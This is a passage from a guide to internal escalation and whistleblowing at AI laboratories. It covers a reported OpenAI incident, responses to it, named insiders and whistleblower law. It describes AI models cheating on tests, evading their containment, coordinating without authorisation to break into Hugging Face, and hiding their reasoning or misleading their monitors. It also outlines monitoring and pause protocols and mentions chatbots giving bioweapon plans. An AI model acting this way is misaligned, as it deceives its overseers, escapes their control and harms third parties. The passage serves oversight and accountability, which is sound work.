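Yang Liang (2026), summarising the newspaper's article for the Chinese site DoNews, adds that employees said Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most daily security decisions. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But the two employees had already reached the executives, so the existence of these channels doesn't address the complaint.

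Outside investigators did not examine any of these decisions. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation from its scope. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents, so messages showing what individual employees argued may still emerge.

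### A missed alarm or an ordinary signal

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team knew, not the whole company, but the criticism is still reasonable because staff could see that models were using the internet without permission, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

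The defence is that the signals looked ordinary before anyone knew the outcome. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says it has corrected the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen. In one part of the May activity, models used exposed credentials on Hugging Face's own site, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting that part to the July attack. The same can't be said of the message board or the shared server's route to the internet, because the main model behind the attack trained while both were available. The attack surprised even a specialist. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, calls it "an absolutely wild incident". Staff can therefore be excused for not foreseeing hundreds of cooperating models, but not for leaving a known containment failure unexplained.

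OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in the summary released the same day that they "should have."

A signal that looks ordinary can still justify a pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a test for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million. If a pause would certainly prevent the break-in, it is worth the money when the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.5% ($100,000 divided by $20 million). If a day's investigation would find the problem only one time in five, the threshold rises to 2.5%. On these figures, the on-call staff could have been 95% sure that the activity was harmless and still had good reason to stop.

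If alerts led to a hundred pauses a year, the pauses would cost $10 million and would be worthwhile only if they prevented at least one such break-in every two years. That expense is a reason to choose carefully which alerts require a pause, but a weak reason to continue after responders have confirmed that models are getting around their restrictions, because this should be much rarer than an unexplained alert.

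On this evidence, the advice of 27 June looks like an understandable mistake, provided the responders didn't know about the administrator access. The restart on 7 July looks worse because, by then, people at OpenAI had seen the restrictions fail three times in six weeks. The greatest weakness was that nobody seems to have presented the three events together to the person approving the restart.

### The escalation protocol

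OpenAI already had a written plan for safety incidents. On 26 August it announced that it was adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that goes against its makers' intentions. The protocol has four parts:

- **Severity triggers** specify which behaviour employees must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Examples include trying to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between models.
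- **A route for observations** ensures that somebody assesses warnings from employees as well as from automatic monitors, and passes them on.
- **Ownership** identifies more precisely which safety, security and other teams must take part.
- **Decision rights** settle who can pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

For the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, OpenAI also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

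Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. An engineer who is unsure can now pause a test without persuading anyone. If the rule had covered the alert on 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the models read the stored secrets.

The wording leaves a gap, though, because a busy person can easily treat an explained alert as a false one. The June alert was accurate, since the models really were moving through the network, but responders had found an explanation for it. It would be better to ask whether the activity stayed within the limits of the test.

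The protocol is also less specific about warnings from employees than about automatic alerts. The 30-minute limit begins when an automatic monitor pages somebody, and OpenAI has announced no similar limit for answering an employee. The May warning came from a team, so no announced time limit would apply to it. Naming the teams that must take part may not settle who decides, since three teams can each assume that another has the authority.

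Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reports a broader criticism by David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework for handling risks and left the company that autumn. He thinks OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without enough careful control. He wants AI laboratories to copy the aviation and nuclear industries, where several layers of protection keep an occasional human error from becoming a disaster. By that standard, other protections should have limited the effect of one mistaken judgement on 27 June.

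### What has happened since

There is little public evidence of how the protocol works in practice. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. The reports show that OpenAI now discloses more, but they are weaker evidence about escalation, because a company that handled an incident badly can still describe it well months later. It would be more informative to know how often employees asked for a pause, how long they waited and how often managers refused.

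OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Spreading safety work across a company can bring that work closer to the people running the tests, but it also makes it more urgent to settle who makes the decisions.

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped to investigate the break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of repeatedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He had been METR's technical contact, and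 wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

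Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three have an interest in defending their reputations, and OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations. But the three say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and a reporting system depends on what employees believe will happen to them if they use it. Anyone whose job includes talking to outside testers should ask for written instructions on what she may share, and follow them.

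### Writing a report that someone has to answer

The events at OpenAI suggest five things that an internal warning should contain. An engineer on call on 27 June could have fitted them on half a page:

| Part | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Observation | "Models in today's security test are exchanging messages through a shared server and using it to reach other machines. They are supposed to be isolated. The logs are in restricted storage." |
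| Why it matters | "The isolation that makes this test safe has failed. We do not know what else the models can reach, or whether other tests have the same problem." |
| Decision requested | "Stop this test and start no similar ones until we know how far the models got and someone outside the test team has checked the repair." |
| Decider | "The head of research security, or her named deputy if she is away." |
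| Time limit | "Please decide within 30 minutes. The on-call engineer will pause the test if we have no answer by then." |

The written observation should give the date and the name of the test, so that someone investigating a different problem later can find it. A record like this of the May and June events could have helped the leaders in July. The writer should also search for earlier sightings and ask colleagues about them, because a second failure is much harder to dismiss than a first. She should separate what she saw from what she suspects, and keep the details of any working attack out of widely shared emails.

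The engineer explains why the finding matters because her reader may not share her expertise. OpenAI's leaders could have heard that models were leaving notes on a server and thought it merely odd. In the example, she reports that a safety measure has failed, without making predictions about Hugging Face or any other victim. She can prove that the measure failed, and that remains true even if nothing bad happens.

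Asking for a specific decision keeps a manager from agreeing with the concern and changing nothing. Improving monitoring could take months and has no obvious end point, while a request to stop one test is small enough to grant immediately. Internet Security Systems agreed in 2005 when Michael Lynn asked to control who could see one attack.

The decider should be one person with the authority to stop the test, because members of a group can each assume that another will reply. If the engineer doesn't know who has that authority, she should ask her manager before the need arises. She should promise an automatic pause only if she has the power to carry it out. Otherwise, she can write that she will take the question to a named senior person when the time runs out.

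The right time limit depends on how quickly the danger could grow. The models broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks after the May sighting, but only four days after the tests resumed. In July, a warning held until the next weekly meeting could have come too late.

The two employees' emails to executives show that a well-written report can still fail. If the person deciding refuses, the engineer should ask in the same thread for the reason and for the evidence that would change the answer. If a manager had written on 7 July that tests could resume unless the models reached the internet again, the manager would have been committed to stopping the tests the next day, when they did. The manager would also have needed to write down who was watching for this, because nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time.

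## Taking a concern outside: a contracted tester and laboratory employees

A researcher who gets no adequate answer inside an organisation can take her concern outside it. More people can then act on the concern, but a contract often limits what she may tell them.

In the summer of 2025, an AI company was paying an outside expert, David Relman, to test a chatbot before its release. Relman is a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. One evening the chatbot gave him a detailed plan for a biological attack. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reports that the answers, which included information he "hadn't thought to ask" for, disturbed him enough that he left his laptop and went for a walk.

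### What Relman could disclose

The company had hired Relman to find such things, so he did not have to decide whether to tell it. It added some safeguards after his tests. He thought them insufficient, but the article does not give his reasons or the changes he had asked for. Other experts in the article describe two common weaknesses in such safeguards, either of which might explain his view. People can get round a chatbot's refusals with well-known prompts, and companies often leave older versions available after they tighten a new one.

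When he spoke to the newspaper in April 2026, he asked it to leave out the name of the pathogen and other specifics because they might inspire an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The article mentions no other terms of that agreement.

Leaving out the pathogen protected the public, but the company's anonymity mainly protected the company, because outsiders could not check whether its new safeguards worked and reporters could not ask it to explain them.

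Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had more freedom. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the transcripts he gave the newspaper came from his own conversations with leading chatbots. He withheld the conversations he considered too dangerous to share, but he could name the products, and the companies responded. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said of one transcript that there was "an enormous difference between a model producing plausible-sounding text" and giving someone what they would need to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations shared with the newspaper weren't detailed enough to let anyone cause harm.

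Critics made much the same objection to the list of poisons that a drug company's software produced in 2021, and the objection has some experimental support. The New York Times cites research, including a study backed by AI companies, which found that chatbots help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not especially useful for the whole series of tasks needed to make a virus.

The objection is weaker when the attacker is already skilled. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts, said that experienced groups may have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon, and that some of the chatbots' logistical advice could help them. Relman's plan also went beyond laboratory work. But the article does not say whether Relman's transcript was among those shown to Kuhn and six other experts, so readers have only Relman's judgement of how dangerous it was. He is well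 qualified to make that judgement and had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

Esvelt and other scientists worried that the publicity might help attackers, but hoped it would push companies to make their products safer. Police in India had already accused a doctor of consulting ChatGPT while trying to prepare a poison, so at least some would-be attackers had thought of using chatbots without the publicity.

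A tester has the most bargaining power before she signs a contract. She can ask for a named person who must respond to any serious finding, a chance to test the fix, and permission to tell a government body if she and the company disagree. Once the product is on sale, a qualified colleague who never signed the agreement can test the public version. He would have to choose his own questions, because she could break her contract by sharing hers.

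### The reported letter to OpenAI's board

Employees can sometimes take a concern directly to the people in charge, but outsiders may never learn whether they did. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later. The Reuters article *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Two people familiar with the matter said the letter warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity.

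The discovery reportedly came from a project called Q*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* explains that the system could solve certain grade-school mathematics problems, and that the researchers saw it as a possible step towards AI with general human abilities. The Reuters sources said the letter was one of several reasons for the dismissal, along with concern about selling new technology before anyone understood its consequences. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not respond to questions.

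Other outlets soon reported denials. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had not contributed to the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* points out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reports that two people familiar with the board's thinking then told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

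All the sources are anonymous, and the same person may have spoken to both The Verge and The Messenger, so counting sources does not settle the matter. The accounts could be compatible if researchers drafted a letter that never reached the full board. It has not been established who wrote the letter, if anyone did, or whether it had any effect on the directors.

If Reuters was right, the researchers were presumably worried about where the method would lead, since a system that does children's arithmetic is not dangerous. The directors would have struggled to act on such a warning unless the researchers also specified which future result should make them stop the work. Anyone who writes to a board should also ask its secretary for a dated acknowledgement, which in this case would have settled whether the board received the letter.

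### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, where his job included forecasting the future of AI, and announced his resignation in April 2024. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract promising not to criticise it. He refused, which put shares he had already earned at risk. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, reports that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Journalists valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million.

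He revealed this on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred former staff for life from criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who signed could not warn colleagues who left later, so the terms stayed hidden until somebody refused to sign.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day Altman promised the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that this applied whether or not they had signed. It dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and said it would release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision for taking back equity, but Vox reported that senior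 leaders, including Altman, had approved it. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, and only five have publicly confirmed their release.

OpenAI probably moved so quickly because the complaint was specific, Vox had documents, and the problem was easy to fix. Kokotajlo's larger worry, that OpenAI would build very powerful AI irresponsibly, had no easy fix. He also noted that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him. By refusing the second agreement, he kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but he still could not reveal what he had learned there. An engineer with a dangerous test result could likewise call her company careless later, but could not publish the logs.

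On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism;
- create anonymous ways to report concerns;
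- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Protection for sharing confidential information is the hardest of these for a company to accept, because each employee would decide for herself which secrets mattered to safety. The employee least worried about disclosure would then tend to decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The request for this protection is easier to defend if the employee has already used an anonymous reporting process and received no adequate answer.

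OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and a new safety committee. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who had helped organise the letter, answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments. Google did not respond to reporters.

Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements that summer. AIWI thinks the case influenced later whistleblower statutes but concedes that the direct link is unknown. Signing does not seem to have made the named signatories unemployable. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler and William Saunders now work at Anthropic. However, they were experienced researchers in a field that had a shortage of them.

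### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first long stage of training a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI.

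In a series of posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build such AI first because no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

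Coxon was warning about competitive pressure, not reporting a dangerous capability he had found in a particular model. He told Axios that he feared the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in their oversight, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, as Gizmodo noted with some bemusement at the size of the reaction. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

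His warning therefore gave Anthropic no test to stop or flaw to repair. He made his most checkable claim a month later, when he told the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. An auditor could test that by picking recent changes at random and asking who had read them.

### How Anthropic responded

According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post on the affair (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's official statement to CBS referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

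Within days Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also told CBS News, in *“For too long the industry lied” about AI risks*, that "we need to slow down." But Coxon had suggested that a remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote in an essay published that week that pacing development did not mean halting training.

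Agreement from people still at Anthropic is better evidence than the resignation alone, because they knew the company well and had something to lose. But it doesn't independently confirm the 10%. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and colleagues who read the same research and talk every day can easily share the same error.

The size of the audience is weaker evidence still. Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against AI data centres in the intervening months. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. paddo thinks the endorsements from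 inside Anthropic made the difference. Both explanations may be right, but a researcher thinking of resigning can't count on similar timing or endorsements.

Critics also noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. The timing shows that he had planned the publicity, but that is a poor reason to doubt him, since the mousepox researchers in 2001 suffered from planning their publicity too little.

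Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon testified voluntarily before the council on 5 October, while it was considering ten bills on AI. Kokotajlo testified under subpoena. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk.

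It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders was already drafting his bill, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

### The anonymous employees of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their human monitors.

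Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point.

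Two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, and neither reply disputed the main claim. But the article doesn't identify a model that failed a particular test or give a failure rate, so an outside expert can't judge whether "difficult to contain" means one escape in ten attempts or one in ten thousand. The sources may have left out these details to protect themselves or to avoid spreading a hazard, but they could probably have said how many tests had failed without helping an attacker.

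### What a review of 22 cases can show

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six cases in which people gave their names and 16 in which they spoke anonymously through journalists. Most of the named cases concern ordinary products or research at large technology companies:

| Person and company | Concern | Change that AIWI reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Safety and the exit agreements | OpenAI changed its exit terms |
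| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm the company knew its products caused | Her testimony shaped EU and British laws |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | His reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features |
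| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of research on AI risks | Google reorganised its work on AI ethics |

The outcomes for the six people were mixed. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he or she had complained about. Gebru was pushed out of Google. Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after he raised his concerns, then won both of the legal cases he brought. He received about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

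The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one of the OpenAI cases, insiders said that the company had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days and had run some of them on earlier versions of the models than it released. One of the xAI cases involved more than 30 current and former workers. AIWI does not report what happened to the people behind these cases, and perhaps can't without exposing them.

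In all six named cases, the person tried internal channels first, and the company changed something after the concern became public. The review cannot show that going public always works, because looking at well-known cases can overstate the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees take concerns outside their companies. Twenty cases become well known, and the company makes changes in 18 of them. The other 180 attract little notice, and the company makes changes in nine. A review of the well-known cases would find a success rate of 90%, but the true rate is 27 out of 200, or 13.5%.

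The same selection makes internal channels look worse than they are. If a manager stops a dangerous test the same afternoon, the engineer who reported it has no reason to call a journalist, and her case never enters the collection. The collection also lacks people who were quietly dismissed or persuaded to sign a settlement, so the review may understate how much speaking up harms those who do it.

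AIWI also chose its 22 cases from more than 70. It worked from public sources and invited the individuals to comment, but did not contact the companies. It is an advocacy group that wants insiders to come forward and puts them in touch with lawyers, so it has some reason to prefer cases where speaking up achieved something. It also defines success generously, since Microsoft never withdrew the image generator Jones complained about. Even if AIWI had picked the six named cases at random, six successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate of about 61%.

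The collection is still useful as a record of what can happen. Krupski's case alone shows that winning in court may not restore a career. AIWI's main practical advice is to see a lawyer who knows this field before raising a concern, even internally, and this advice does not depend on any success rate. But if the result is urgent, such as a model escaping its test environment, the engineer should report it internally at once and call the lawyer afterwards.

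### Staying, resigning or speaking anonymously

An engineer with a specific finding usually has good reason to stay, at least at first. She can repeat the test, check whether the fix worked and notice if the problem comes back. She can't do any of this after she leaves, and her replacement may be less worried than she was.

Staying can also achieve nothing, as Alex Turner found at Google DeepMind. He opposed a contract with the Pentagon and sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and proposed oversight. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports Turner's testimony to the New York council that Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy executives, and that Google signed the contract before they had finished evaluating them. Turner left in June 2026. By his account, nobody rejected his proposal, but Google did not have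 to wait for an answer before signing, so he might have done better to ask for a short delay before sending the 25 pages.

Some employees keep their jobs and speak publicly under their own names, as Hubinger and Marks did. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. This gives the public a source who still knows what is happening inside, but it depends on the employer's tolerance. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that October. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, but a junior engineer there would be rash to assume she had Hubinger's freedom. A joint letter spreads the risk among its signatories. It suits a general demand, such as slower development, better than a dangerous test result, because the organisers would have to share the result with everyone they asked to sign.

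Resigning makes a warning more believable, especially when it costs the person money. It also removes the fear of dismissal. But the person may still reveal only what her contracts allow, and she can usually resign only once. Michael Lynn's first resignation in 2005 changed his employer's behaviour because the company wanted him back and he had one demand it could easily meet. Someone about to resign over a particular test should therefore say beforehand what would persuade her to stay.

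Coxon raised the best argument against staying when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If everyone who is worried stays because somebody else would do the work, people who think the work should stop help it continue. This argument has more force for a pretraining researcher like Coxon than for a safety tester, because losing a pretraining researcher makes the company less able to build stronger models, while losing a tester makes it less able to notice what those models can do.

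Money also affects what an employee can do. Coxon had equity from a previous job, and Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth. An engineer with debts or a work visa tied to her employer may have far less choice, and her staying is not evidence that she doubts her own warning.

Anonymity protects a source only if many people could have supplied the information. Two dozen people describing a debate across two large companies are fairly safe, but if only five people have seen a test result, investigators have only five suspects. AIWI describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security staff built to identify which employees had access to leaked information by comparing news reports with internal messages and documents. An engineer who finds a dangerous capability may be the only person who knows about it, which makes anonymity nearly useless to her in the first days.

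An anonymous warning is also hard to believe unless others can check the evidence without knowing who supplied it. A scientist in the American Midwest who feared professional reprisal gave The New York Times a chatbot's answer but didn't let it print his name. That worked reasonably well because the chatbot was on the market and other experts could assess the answer. The letter to OpenAI's board had no named author and no text that anyone could read, and three years later people still can't establish whether it existed.

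If the engineer decides to resign, she should first make sure a colleague with the authority to act has her written account of the finding and knows where the logs are. She should leave the logs in the company's restricted storage. She should have a lawyer read any exit agreement before she signs it, even if the company sets a short deadline.

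## Channels and legal protection at the end of 2026

An engineer who wants to report a dangerous result and keep her job needs to know whom the law lets her tell. In the United States this depends largely on the state. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to protect AI whistleblowers. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found only two companies publicly known to meet that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. More probably meet it by now, but a company might not publish how much computation it used, so an employee can't always tell whether the law applies to her employer.

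### What SB 53 protects

The law gives most protection to a "covered employee", defined in FindLaw's copy of the statute as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include losing control of a model, if that injures somebody, and the theft of a model, if that causes damage. An engineer who runs safety evaluations almost certainly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

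She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute by doing at least one of these things:

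- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The engineer doesn't have to be right, but she has to estimate things that nobody can measure well. The statute sets no minimum probability, so she must guess whether a 1% chance of disaster is "material". The statute also excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere. A company could use that exclusion against a tester whose chatbot gave weapons advice.

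The Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. That reading would exclude the most obvious danger from the model the engineer tested, which is that criminals will use it to break into computers. She has a stronger case if she reports that the model completed the break-in without human help, since that is what her test measured.

California's general whistleblower law offers an easier route. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and SB 53 gives frontier developers new legal duties. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within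 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An engineer should therefore compare her finding with the company's published framework before she tries to estimate casualties. If the company skipped a test that the framework requires, she can report that without proving that anyone would die.

A covered employee may take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general runs a hotline for such reports. Journalists are not on the list, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, so even a fully protected report may lead to no action.

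### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to FindLaw's text of the section on retaliation, the company must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

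Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

If the company dismisses her three weeks after her report and calls it a reorganisation, she has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the meantime, she can ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

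These rules help an employee who is willing to sue. The state's fine for retaliation is unlikely to deter anyone, since it is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue receives in under eleven minutes.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the attorney general to produce an anonymised annual report, starting in 2027, on the reports received from covered employees. The annual reports will give outsiders some evidence of how people use the law.

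### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not protect people who report dangers. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a section on retaliation that covered employees, contractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 leaves it out. (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* places the removal in an earlier amendment, but agrees about the result.)

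An employee in New York may still be better off than one in California. The Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that don't involve breaking the law. It can also apply when only one person is at risk. Someone who reads only the RAISE Act could miss these protections.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a broader federal bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a superior at work. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay twice the lost wages, and no contract could waive these rights.

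The bill would protect reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, slightly overstate this as protection for disclosing the danger itself. An engineer who called a regulator before her managers had seen her test result might have no failure to report.

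The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has progressed slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By 3 August the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, was one on intimate images published without consent. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so anyone hoping to rely on the amendment should have a lawyer check whether the final bill includes it.

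A federal law could also remove protection. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft bill would let the government stop dangerous releases but would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections.

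### The European Union

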